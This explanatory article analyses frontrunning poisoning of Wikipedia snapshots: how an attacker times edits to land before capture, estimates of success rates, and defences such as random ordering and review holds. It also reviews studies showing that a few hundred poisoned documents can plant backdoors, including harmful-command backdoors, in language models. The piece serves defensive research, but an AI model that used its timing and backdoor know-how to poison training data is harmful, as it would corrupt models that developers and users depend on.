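None of the protections described so far, from a plain hash to a public log, stops an attacker who changes the content before the maintainer records it. Suppose the lighthouse has its own Wikipedia article, and an attacker rewrites a sentence in it at 11.30. At noon, the maintainer's software copies the article into a snapshot. The hash check then goes like this:

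1. The recorded item, x, already contains the attacker's sentence.
2. The maintainer computes h = H(x), which is the correct hash of the poisoned article.
3. A client downloads the snapshot a year later and receives x′. It is identical to x, because nobody has altered the snapshot.
4. The client computes H(x′), finds that it equals h, and keeps the article.

Nothing has gone wrong at any step. The maintainer was honest, the copy is accurate and the client checked it. A stronger hash function would make no difference, because this attacker doesn't need a second preimage or a collision. (Someone who prepares an MD5 collision also has to act before the capture, but must then swap the files afterwards.)

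### Why a better check would not help

Signatures, Merkle trees and logs don't change this result. Suppose the lighthouse article could have either of two histories. In one, a careful editor wrote the text x in good faith. In the other, an attacker wrote the same text, and a moderator removed it after the capture. The maintainer records x either way. The item's hash and the dataset's Merkle root depend only on the recorded content, so they are the same in both histories, and the maintainer signs and logs the same root. A client who has only the file and these values can't tell the histories apart, so any rule for accepting the article must give the same answer in both.

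The client can still filter the text for abuse or nonsense and so reject a crude edit, but the hash does not help with this. To learn whether a sentence came from an attacker, the client needs information from outside the file, such as who made the last edit and whether moderators later undid it.

If a client fetched the restored article from the live site, the hash would differ from h and the client would discard the accurate version. The same check limits what a brief edit can do to a dataset distributed as URLs with hashes. If the maintainer hashes a picture while an attacker's version is online, and moderators then restore the original, every client who checks the hash will drop the original. The dataset loses an item, but nobody trains on the attacker's picture. To poison those clients, the attacker would need the altered picture to stay online until they download it.

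Reviewers of the poisoning study objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and Carlini and colleagues accepted this in their reply. They conceded more than they needed to, because the objection applies to split-view poisoning but not to frontrunning. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes checksums with its Wikipedia snapshots, and a snapshot containing an attacker's edit still passes them.

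### Pinning preserves the edit

The snapshot keeps the attacker's sentence even after moderators correct the live article. Clients who always download the newest version will lose the sentence when the next snapshot comes out, but it will remain in the data of anyone who pins the old version so that other people can repeat the work.

Carlini and colleagues write that the snapshot will contain the malicious content "forever", but Wikimedia deletes old snapshots from its own servers after about six months. Researchers who depend on a particular version therefore make permanent copies. One collection, Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017*, preserves files from seven language editions so that others can reproduce studies based on them. These files record edits rather than article text, but people archive the text for the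 same reason. For example, the Hugging Face copy of Wikipedia labelled 20231101 has probably outlasted Wikimedia's original.

The edit also spreads to other datasets. The DBpedia team builds its public database of facts from Wikipedia snapshots. If an attacker changed the date in the lighthouse's fact box just before the snapshot, DBpedia could contain the wrong date until its next release, long after Wikipedia's moderators corrected it.

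### How predictable the capture was in 2022

Wikipedia does not allow people to crawl the live site for training data and offers snapshots instead, so most clients receive the articles as they stood when the snapshot captured them. An attacker who edits an article at a random moment will usually fail, because moderators are likely to undo the edit before the next snapshot. The attack becomes practical only if the attacker can predict the capture time. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this was possible using Wikipedia's snapshots from 2022.

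Each snapshot began on a known date and took nearly a day to complete. Several programs worked in parallel, each reading its share of the articles in order of ID number. Two articles could be captured many hours apart, so knowing the start date alone would not help an attacker much. But the order stayed the same and the pace hardly changed from one snapshot to the next. If the software had reached the lighthouse article ten hours after the start last time, it would probably do so again.

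Wikimedia did not publish a capture time for each article, so Carlini and colleagues had to infer it. Wikipedia records the time of every edit, and anyone can see which edits a snapshot contains. The capture must have happened between the last edit the snapshot includes and the first one it leaves out. By comparing many articles, they narrowed this interval until their estimate could be off by at most 27 minutes on average.

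They then used these estimates to predict the capture times in the next snapshot. Most predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes. Allowing for both sources of error, they concluded that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the capture, on average.

### How long a bad edit stays up

The edit also has to survive until the capture. Carlini and colleagues considered it unethical to measure this directly by vandalising articles and waiting, so they collected every edit to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and searched the editors' comments for words such as "revert" and the abbreviation "rv". They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it and recorded the time between the two.

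| Time since the edit | Edits still in place, as a share of those that editors later reverted |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 35% |
| 1 hour | about 32% |
| 1 day | about 10% |

Half of the bad edits to Wikipedia were gone within five minutes, but nearly two thirds of the rest were still there an hour later. Moderators and automated tools catch obvious vandalism almost at once, but what they miss at first may stay until somebody happens to read the page.

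A single value for the detection time Δ does not show this spread. Carlini and colleagues give an average of 2.5 hours for the English Wikipedia, which would be too long for half of the edits and far too short for others. The true average is also probably higher. If a tenth of the edits lasted more than a day, those alone would contribute at least 2.4 hours to it.

The measurement probably overstates how quickly moderators revert bad edits. When one reversion removes several bad edits in a row, the method times only the last. It also leaves out bad edits that nobody has noticed and reversions whose comments lack the expected words. On the other hand, editors also revert honest mistakes and edits they disagree with, and these may last longer than an attacker's edits would.

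### The success estimate

To combine the two measurements, Carlini and colleagues imagined an attacker who edits every article once. Let p_i be the predicted capture time of article i. The attacker edits the article at p_i + a, where a is a shift that is the same for all articles. A negative a means editing before the predicted time. The share of edits that end up in the snapshot is

A(a) = (1/N) × Σ S_i(a) × B_i(a)

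where the sum runs over all N articles and

- S_i(a) is the probability that nobody reverts the edit before the capture;
- B_i(a) is 1 if the attacker makes the edit before the capture, and 0 otherwise.

An edit therefore fails if the attacker makes it after the software has copied the article, in which case B_i is 0. Editing earlier makes this less likely, but it gives moderators more time to revert the edit, which lowers S_i.

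To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an attacker predicts that the software will copy three articles at noon, but it copies them at 11.40, 12.00 and 12.30. Suppose also that an edit has a 60% chance of surviving for up to 15 minutes, a 50% chance for up to 45 minutes and a 40% chance for longer.

| Time of the edits | Article copied at 11.40 | Article copied at 12.00 | Article copied at 12.30 | A(a) |
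|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.55 | 0 (too late) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 37% |
| 11.35 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 11.00 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 43% |

The latest edits come too late for the first article. The earliest edits are in time for all three articles but give moderators longer to find them. The attacker does best by editing at a time between these two. Better predictions of when each article will be captured would improve the result, because the attacker could edit closer to each capture without missing any.

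For the real calculation, the researchers knew only an interval for each capture time. They conservatively counted an edit as successful only if it came before the earliest possible capture and survived until the latest possible one. Across the range of shifts they tried, the highest value of A(a) was 0.065, so about 6.5% of the edits would have reached the snapshot.

The 6.5% figure looks lower than the formula should produce from the reversion times in the same paper. An edit made a day before the predicted capture would almost never be too late, and about 10% of the reverted edits lasted at least a day. The formula should therefore give nearly 10% for that shift, and the best shift can't do worse. Carlini and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have searched a narrower range of shifts, or their calculation may include a correction that the published formula leaves out.

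### What 6.5% of Wikipedia means

Carlini and colleagues describe the result as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could have poisoned. Taken literally, this would require an edit to every article. The English Wikipedia had about 6.5 million articles in 2022, so this would have taken roughly 75 edits a second for a whole day. They acknowledge that IP bans and limits on editing speed would probably prevent this.

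The 6.5% figure is more useful as the chance that one edit succeeds. An attacker who made 1,000 edits could expect about 65 of them to reach the snapshot. This reading also changes the researchers' comparison of 6.5% with the 0.01% that some earlier attacks need, which they describe as orders of magnitude smaller. On the English Wikipedia, 0.01% is 650 articles, and an attacker would need to attempt 10,000 edits to get 650 into the snapshot. Wikipedia's moderators would probably notice that many malicious edits in one day.

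A small attack on a few chosen articles is more realistic. Someone who wants a model to repeat one false claim might need to change only the handful of pages that discuss it. The 6.5% average for all of Wikipedia is a poor guide to that attacker's chance of success, because some pages have many regular readers and others have almost none. Administrators can also lock frequently vandalised articles against new accounts. The chance could be well above 6.5% for an article about an obscure lighthouse and close to zero for a president's biography.

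### How far to trust the estimate

The study's weaknesses don't all point in the same direction.

| Choice in the study | Likely effect on the 6.5% |
|---|---|
| Nobody made any test edits | Unknown |
| The researchers chose a with hindsight | Slightly too high |
| They ignored rate limits and bans | Too high for a large attack |
| They allowed one attempt per article | Too low for a determined attacker |
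| They used the worst end of each capture interval | Too low |

The most important limitation is the absence of test edits. The reversion times come from edits people happened to make between 2021 and 2022, many of them careless or childish. A well-written sentence with a false date might last for months. But a coordinated attack might do much worse than ordinary vandalism, because a moderator who finds one bad edit can look up the same account's other edits and undo them all. The formula treats edits as independent, so it can't account for this.

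The hindsight is a smaller problem. Carlini and colleagues chose the shift that worked best on the same snapshot they used to measure success, but a real attacker would have to choose it in advance. They expected that more data from past snapshots would provide a good value. That is plausible, because they adjusted only one number for millions of articles and so could hardly have fitted it to chance differences between the articles.

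Ignoring repeated attempts makes the attack look weaker, because an attacker could restore a reverted edit and force moderators to remove it again. But repetition attracts attention, and Wikipedia usually blocks accounts that keep restoring bad edits. The gain from repeated attempts depends on how easily an attacker could open new accounts, which the study did not measure.

The researchers did not train a model on poisoned Wikipedia articles, but for split-view poisoning they did train one on LAION-400M with replaced pictures. The Wikipedia result therefore shows that an attacker could have put text into a widely used dataset, but not how a model trained on that text would have behaved.

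### Other languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated the estimate for 35 of the 39 non-English languages in Wiki-40B, a dataset for training multilingual models. They could not obtain the German, Chinese and Czech snapshots for the period, and Tagalog had too little data. The estimated success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The rate was higher than in English for 22 of the 35 languages.

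They attribute this mainly to timing. The software finishes a small Wikipedia sooner, so predictions are less likely to go wrong. A small Wikipedia also changes less between snapshots, so the software's pace is steadier. Some of the larger editions, including Spanish and Italian, had results close to those for English.

The lowest rates may reflect the method more than the moderation. In editions that people rarely edit, a long time can pass between the last edit in a snapshot and the first one outside it. This makes the capture interval wide, and taking its worst end on both sides produces a very low estimate. Carlini and colleagues mention Slovak and Slovenian as examples. The search for reversion comments was also rougher outside English, because none of the researchers actively contributed to any edition and they had to work out the usual terms from samples.

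A high rate in a small language matters more than the same rate in English. Developers have many other sources of English text, but for some languages Wikipedia supplies much of the good text available. The multilingual version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was trained only on the 104 largest Wikipedias.

### How much Wikipedia matters to a model

Wikipedia's share of English training data has fallen a long way since BERT. Carlini and colleagues report that it made up more than 75% of the words in the original BERT's training set, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a large text collection from 2020. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* puts it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set, and argues that research on poisoning should therefore look beyond Wikipedia. (It also describes Carlini and colleagues as having poisoned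 Wikipedia, although they made no edits.)

If an attacker could change 6.5% of the Wikipedia articles in Dolma 3, the changed articles would make up only about 0.004% of its documents. That is above the 0.001% that was enough for certain attacks in earlier experiments, but the comparison overstates the attacker's influence, because an edited article may contain one false sentence among hundreds of accurate ones, while poisoning experiments typically use items designed entirely for the attack.

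The number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the size of the model or dataset. At a success rate of 6.5%, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get 250 into a snapshot. That is fewer than the 10,000 in the earlier calculation, but one person making that many in a day would still be conspicuous.

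A small share of poisoned text can also have a larger effect than its size suggests, because developers don't give every document equal weight. They tend to trust Wikipedia and may repeat it during training. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-3 on its Wikipedia data about 3.4 times but used less than half of its filtered web pages even once. A false sentence in Wikipedia would therefore have had more influence on GPT-3 than the same sentence on an ordinary website.

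### What has happened since 2022

Carlini and colleagues told researchers at Wikimedia about the attack before publishing it, and Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness. Carlini's team also proposed changing the timing of the snapshots.

Wikimedia has since replaced part of the procedure they studied. In January 2026, it decided to publish article text from a newer export system and to produce snapshots less often, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The new export uses a stored table of page content, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. Wikimedia says the new files are more stable and the change is meant to guarantee a reliable service, and neither page mentions poisoning.

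The prediction errors from 2022 therefore don't show how exposed today's snapshots are. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on the new system or replicated the original study on the old one. The general argument still applies to both systems, because any snapshot that takes an article's latest text will include a bad edit if moderators have not yet undone it.

There is also no publicly known case of frontrunning against a training dataset. The closest documented events involve publishers who control their own pages and so don't have to act before a moderator reverts their changes. For example, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding material from a network of pro-Kremlin websites in Common Crawl.

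Official advice blurs this difference. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025), summarizing guidance that the NSA and its partners issued in May 2025, describes frontrunning poisoning as inserting malicious data before a dataset is collected. That wording would also cover a malicious page that has been online for years. A maintainer who reads it that way might expect a short delay before each snapshot to protect against both last-minute edits and long-standing malicious pages, but a delay helps only if someone is reviewing the page.

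Past frontrunning should be easier to look for than past split-view poisoning. A server that once sent altered pictures may leave no trace, but Wikipedia keeps a public history of almost every edit. A researcher could take an old snapshot, list the edits in it that moderators later reverted, and check whether unusually many of them came shortly before the capture. Some vandalism gets into every snapshot by chance, so a few such edits wouldn't prove an attack. The check should reveal a large campaign but would probably miss an attacker who changed only a dozen obscure articles.

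## Delaying and randomising the snapshot

Frontrunning works because the attacker's edit has to stay online for only a short time. When Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack to Wikimedia, they proposed two ways to lengthen that time.

Let d = t_i − t̂_i be the time between the attacker's edit and the capture. If moderators take Δ to undo the edit, the snapshot includes it when d is less than Δ and misses it when d is greater. In the earlier lighthouse example, d is 30 minutes and Δ is two hours, so the snapshot includes the edit.

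A maintainer has little influence over Δ but controls the capture. It can make the capture time unpredictable, so that an attacker can no longer time an edit to land just before it. Or it can keep accepting corrections for a period T after the capture, so that the edit stays in the snapshot only if moderators take longer than d + T to undo it.

### Copying articles in random order

Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikimedia copy articles in a random order instead of by ID number. An attacker would still know when the snapshot starts, but not when the software will reach a particular article.

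Suppose the snapshot takes T hours and the software is equally likely to copy the article at any moment during them. The attacker edits the article at the start, and moderators undo the edit Δ hours later. The snapshot includes the edit only if the copying happens in those first Δ hours, so as long as Δ is less than T, the probability is

P = Δ / T

If malicious edits to the English Wikipedia last 2.5 hours on average and a randomised snapshot takes 24 hours, the snapshot has about a 10% chance of capturing a given edit, so about 90% of targeted articles are safe. Editing later doesn't help the attacker. An edit made at hour 10 stays live until hour 12.5, which is still 2.5 hours of the snapshot, and an edit made in the last two hours has even less time to be captured.

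The 10% isn't comparable with the 6.5% that Carlini and colleagues estimated for the attack without any defence. Their estimate is deliberately cautious, while the 10% is based on the assumption that every edit lasts exactly 2.5 hours.

The maintainer has to draw a new random order for every snapshot and keep it secret until the copying is finished. If the maintainer used the same order each month, an attacker could reconstruct it from the edits in the last snapshot, as Carlini and colleagues did with the ID order.

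### What the average hides

No real article has the average detection time. With a 24-hour snapshot in random order, the attacker's chance depends heavily on how long the edit lasts:

| How long the edit stays up | Chance that the snapshot includes it |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.3% |
| 1 hour | 4% |
| 2.5 hours | 10% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours or more | 100% |

About half of the reverted edits in the 2022 data lasted less than five minutes, and they add less than 0.2 percentage points to the attacker's average chance. The 10% that lasted at least a day add 10 points, because the snapshot is certain to include them. The rest add between 1 and 23 points, depending on how quickly they were reverted. If the share of surviving edits falls by the same amount with each doubling of the time since the edit, the attacker's overall chance is about 17%.

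A fairer comparison is with an attacker who can predict the time of capture to within an hour. About 32% of the reverted edits lasted that long, so a random order would roughly halve the risk. Nearly all of the improvement would come from articles that moderators already watch closely. Randomising would barely hinder an attacker who chooses a page that nobody has corrected for months.

The estimate also assumes that the attacker gives up after one reversion. If the attacker restores the sentence every time moderators remove it, each edit covers another 2.5 hours, so ten cover the whole day. Carlini and colleagues therefore also assume that the attacker can't get around Wikipedia's blocks with Sybil accounts, which are accounts that one person runs while posing as several people.

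Shuffling also does little for a small Wikipedia unless the maintainer slows the snapshot down. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* (2025), a page on the public task tracker used by Wikimedia's engineers, lists how long a test of their new export system took for each wiki. The English Wikipedia took just over 26 hours, the German one under five and the Italian one a little over two. If the software copied articles in random order over those periods, and bad edits lasted 2.5 hours in every language, the attacker's chance of success would be about 9% in English and 52% in German. In Italian, an edit made at the start would always succeed, because the snapshot would finish before the moderators responded. A maintainer could avoid this by spreading every wiki's captures over at least a full day.

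### Holding the copy for review

Carlini and colleagues consider their other proposal more comprehensive. The maintainer takes a copy, waits, corrects it and only then publishes it. For the lighthouse article, with a hold of one day, it would work like this:

1. At noon on Monday, the software copies the article, including the sentence the attacker added at 11.30.
2. The maintainer keeps the copy unpublished.
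3. At 13.30, a moderator removes the sentence from the live article.
4. At noon on Tuesday, the maintainer looks up the changes that trusted moderators have made since the copy and applies them to it. The sentence disappears.
5. The maintainer computes the hash of the corrected article and publishes both.

The hold keeps ordinary edits made after Monday noon out of the copy, so every ordinary edit that enters it has had at least a day of review. An attacker therefore gains very little by predicting the capture time. Copying the live article on Tuesday would be simpler, but the attacker would then make the edit at 11.30 that day.

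The maintainer may apply only trusted moderators' changes for the same reason. Anyone can revert an edit on Wikipedia. If the maintainer accepted every reversion, an attacker could wait until 11.55 on Tuesday, too late for anyone to review the change, and "revert" the article to an old version with a false date or delete an accurate paragraph.

A short list of trusted accounts, such as Wikipedia's elected administrators, is hard for an attacker to join, but it leaves out the ordinary editors and automated tools that make many of the useful reversions. A longer list catches more vandalism but gives the attacker more accounts to steal or imitate.

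Applying a reversion can also be difficult when someone else has edited the article first. Suppose an unknown editor rewrites the introduction at 12.45 on Monday, before the moderator removes the false sentence. The moderator's version then contains the new introduction, which nobody has reviewed. The maintainer has to transfer only the removal of the sentence, and a person may have to decide how to do this if both changes affect the same paragraph.

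The maintainer must also compute the final hash after the review. A hash from Monday noon would match the poisoned article, so every client that checked against it would reject the corrected version. The maintainer could still publish the Monday hash that day as a record of the first copy, then publish a list of corrections on Tuesday. Outsiders with access to the first copy could then confirm that nothing else had changed.

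### How much a day of waiting would catch

Carlini and colleagues estimate from reversion times on the English Wikipedia that extending the window from five minutes to one day would raise the share of edits reverted from 50% to 90%, reducing the share that survives by a factor of five.

How much a hold reduces the share of malicious edits that survive depends on how close to the capture the attacker can make the edit. A starting point of five minutes assumes an attacker with almost perfect timing. If the attacker can only get within an hour, a one-day hold would reduce the surviving share from 32% to 10%, a factor of about three. Carlini and colleagues' figures include reversions by anyone, whereas the hold would apply only those made by trusted moderators.

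More recent data suggest that a much larger share of edits could outlast the hold. In May 2026, the Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, measured how long 467 million reverted edits had stayed up, to help decide how far back a daily data process should look for reversions. The results show what holds of different lengths would have caught if the maintainer had accepted every reversion:

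| Length of the hold | Reverted within that time | Still in place |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 55% | 45% |
| 7 days | 62% | 38% |
| 30 days | 70% | 30% |
| 90 days | 77% | 23% |
| 1 year | 87% | 13% |

This result differs from the 90% that Carlini and colleagues found after one day at least partly because the two counts differ in scope and method. Carlini and colleagues relied on editors' comments from 18 months of the English Wikipedia. The 2026 query covers every Wikimedia project since 2001 and counts an edit as reverted if a later edit restored the exact text of an earlier version. It therefore includes ordinary disagreements and clean-ups by bots. The 30 projects where reversions most often came in a later month are all Wiktionaries, Wikipedia's sister dictionaries, and routine bot work is a more likely reason than vandalism.

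For deliberate vandalism in English, the older figure is probably more accurate. But long delays also occur outside small dictionaries. By xcollazo's figures, about 26 million reverted edits on the English Wikipedia alone had lasted more than a year. The table shows that the benefit of waiting declines quickly, since extending the hold from two days to a week would catch only another 7% of the edits.

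### Edits that moderators miss

Both defences rely on somebody noticing the edit. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose articles that few people read, or languages with few moderators. On such a page, Δ may be months, so neither randomising capture times over a day nor waiting a day would help. Holding the article for longer wouldn't help either if nobody visits the page, so the maintainer would have to ask a moderator to review the recent changes.

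On some language editions of Wikipedia, such as the German one, readers who aren't logged in normally see the latest version of an article that an experienced editor has approved. A maintainer could capture that version instead of the newest one. This wouldn't require a fixed waiting period, but the captured text would be out of date wherever reviewers had fallen behind.

Edits that look valid to people are harder to deal with. Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker who makes small changes over time that affect only what a model learns. For example, someone might add the same unusual but grammatical phrase to hundreds of articles about one company. Each edit would seem harmless to the moderator checking it, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared them all. Giving moderators more time doesn't help if they don't recognise an edit as bad. On most of the web, nobody reviews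 changes to a page, so holding back the snapshot would give the maintainer no corrections to apply.

### Wikimedia's exports since the disclosure

Wikimedia does not appear to have adopted either defence. Its public task records from 2025 and 2026 describe a new export system in some detail, but they don't mention a random capture order or a hold for review.

In 2022, Wikimedia started each snapshot of the English Wikipedia on the 1st or 20th of the month. In January 2026, its engineers stopped the mid-month runs of both the old and the new system, and the run due on 20 January never started. A reply to *SQL metadata files problem* (The Anome, 2026), which asked about files that a Wikipedia bot needed, confirmed that Wikimedia now produces those files only on the 1st. An attacker therefore has one opportunity a month instead of two, but can still look up the date.

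The old system also remains in use for "pages-articles", which contains the current text of articles without their discussion pages or history and is therefore a natural choice for training a language model. *Wikimedia Downloads*, the Wikimedia Foundation's main download page, marks the old XML files as deprecated and directs users to the new ones, but a developer explained in the January discussion that this applied only to two sets of files and that there was no plan to remove "pages-articles". If the old software still processes articles in order of ID, the original attack may still work against this file.

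The new system keeps a table with the current version of every page on every wiki and updates it daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). The export writes its files from stored tables such as this one. The order in which it writes them probably no longer affects which version of an article is included in the export, because that depends on when the tables were last updated.

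If all articles in a wiki have the same cut-off, frontrunning could be easier, because an attacker needs to predict only one time instead of millions. The attacker could find the previous cut-off by checking which edits the last export included. In xcollazo's data, the English Wikipedia received 174,012 edits on one day in March 2026, or about two per second, so an attacker could find a shared cut-off almost to the second. The attacker would still have to hope that the next cut-off came at the same time of day, and nobody appears to have tested this.

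An early plan on Wikimedia Phabricator aimed to publish the files with a delay of at most two days. Wikimedia's engineers first tried to update the underlying data every hour, but the updates kept taking longer than an hour, so they switched to daily updates. Holding the files back for a day or more would conflict with the aim of fresh data, though perhaps not by much, since the test export of the English Wikipedia's full history took more than a day to write.

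The new export does provide better hashes. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes how engineers replaced MD5 and SHA-1 with SHA-256, and how the software writes a list of hashes after it successfully exports a wiki. Hold and review also requires hashing the finished files, but this export has no review before the hashing.

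A maintainer could also publish a quality signal with each article, such as an estimate of how likely editors are to revert its latest edit, so that clients could leave out risky versions. In *Spike*, a 2025 Wikimedia Phabricator discussion of the new tables, one participant suggested a table of such predictions, but only as an idea. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial data service, is another possible source. A 2024 copy of its list of updates appears to mention credibility signals, but it is unclear whether the service's snapshots include any in 2026.

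### Delays that clients can apply themselves

Clients don't have to wait for Wikimedia to change its process, because the new system also exports every earlier version of each page. A client could set a cut-off a week before the end of this history, take the lighthouse article as it stood then, and apply any trusted reversions from the following week. This gives the same protection as a one-week hold by the maintainer.

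The history also lets the client choose a different random moment in the past month for each article and use the version that was online then. An edit that lasted 2.5 hours would have about a 0.3% chance of being captured, compared with 10% when the captures fall within a single day. Edits that lasted for months would still get into the snapshot, and some of the text would be up to a month out of date.

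The main drawback is the extra processing, because the history of the English Wikipedia contains more than 1.3 billion versions and a client who wants only the current text would normally download a small fraction of that. The new data also have faults. Wikimedia Phabricator's 2026 task *MediaWiki content history dataset issues* lists duplicate page titles and inaccuracies in the process that reconciles the tables with the live wikis. If the history missed a reversion, the client would keep the vandalised version.

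A client with less computing power could compare two consecutive monthly snapshots and keep only the sentences that appear in both. The attacker's sentence would then have to stay online for a month, or get into two snapshots separately. The comparison would also remove accurate sentences that editors had added or reworded during the month, though most of those would return in the next comparison.

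## Malicious pages planted long before the crawl

A Wikipedia vandal has to get an edit into a snapshot before a moderator removes it, but a website's owner has no moderator to worry about. For example, an attacker could register a domain in 2024, fill it with articles about lighthouses, including one with a false account of a shipwreck, and keep the site up until a crawler copies it in 2026.

Because nobody will ever remove the article, the attacker can publish it on any date before the capture. The same applies to a comment on someone else's website if the owner never deletes comments.

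Hashes, fixed copies and timing defences would therefore all leave the shipwreck article in place.

An attacker who puts up a new page is less certain to reach the dataset than one who buys an expired domain whose addresses are already in it. A crawler has to find the new page, and developers' filters have to keep it.

### Why Common Crawl is the hard case

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, which contains more than 300 billion pages according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The July 2026 crawl alone has 2.14 billion pages, and a reviewer who spent one second on each would need 68 years.

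The earlier defences all depend on checks or corrections that Common Crawl lacks. A hash check compares a download with a version that somebody has already accepted. LAION's software at least scored each picture against its caption before listing it, but Common Crawl's first copy of a page is whatever the server sent. Most websites also have no editors whose corrections a maintainer could apply while holding back a snapshot.

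A maintainer would have trouble rejecting pages for changing too much between crawls, because web pages have no normal amount of change. A newspaper's front page is different every day, and a shop may replace its entire site overnight. A new page has no earlier version to compare with.

### How few documents may be enough

The size of these datasets once seemed to offer some protection. If an attacker had to control 0.1% of the training text, poisoning a dataset of 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) would take 260 million malicious tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more malicious text to poison a larger dataset.

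The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. In each setup, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally without it. Souly and colleagues tested for this by adding the trigger to a prompt and measuring the rise in perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled output. The rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with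 100.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens, approximately | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the share had decided the result, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest.

In a second experiment, the researchers resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. They found the same in fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little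 difference.

However, 250 documents is not a general threshold. Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that produces gibberish partly because it is easy to measure, and they did not test whether it survives fine-tuning or whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. Further training on clean data slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. The researchers placed the documents directly in the training data, so none had to get past a crawler or a filter. Their largest test used 260 billion tokens, while developers now use up to 20 trillion.

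### Limits and support from 2026

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* supports the idea that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Its experiments used models trained on text that favoured one company over a competitor. A model with 65 million parameters and 0.01% poison received about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and one with 709 million parameters and 0.001% poison received about 284,000. Their preference for the favoured company was 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points higher than that of clean models, a similar effect despite the tenfold difference in share. Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the increase to 5.5 points in the smaller model and 1.5 points in the larger one.

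Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a different backdoor behaviour, issuing a harmful command when a trigger is present, survived much better. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts with one type of trigger, and for 10.5% with another. The attack succeeded more often in larger models.

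That 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, in a single run with the weaker trigger, the rate fell from 20% of prompts to 1.4%. Ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed therefore produced only a faint version of this more complicated behaviour. (All of the models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of number from that of share.)

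Clean data can also dilute a very small attack during fine-tuning. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), poisoned examples taught models to answer someone called Michael in German. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once each batch (the examples used in one training step) contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500, the effect persisted even among 400,000 clean examples. Clean data sometimes helped the attack. Across a wide range of poisoned-example counts, one model learned to single out Michael only when the training set also contained clean examples.

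The share still matters to an attacker who simply wants to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how perplexity on clean text rises with the poisoned share ε, and found that the relative increase Δ_P roughly follows

Δ_P ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has been trained. If a were 1, for example, halving the share would halve the damage. A larger dataset therefore does protect against this kind of attack if the attacker's output stays the same.

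For backdoors, a percentage can make an attack look harder than it is. The CLIP experiment on LAION-400M used 1,000 pictures per target, or 0.00025% of the list. Nobody has shown that a list ten times as long would require 10,000 pictures, though a reader could infer this from the percentage. To assess the risk, a maintainer needs to estimate how many documents an attacker could get into the dataset and which behaviours that number could produce.

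### What the Pravda network has achieved

The best-documented campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, counts more than 5.8 million articles across 87 sites since 2014.

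The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, thinks this material is probably flooding training data, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming". However, its researchers describe influencing chatbots only as a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. DFRLab considers that intent almost certain.

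A page in Common Crawl has not necessarily been used to train a model, because developers may filter it out first. A chatbot can repeat a page it was never trained on, because many chatbots search the web while they answer.

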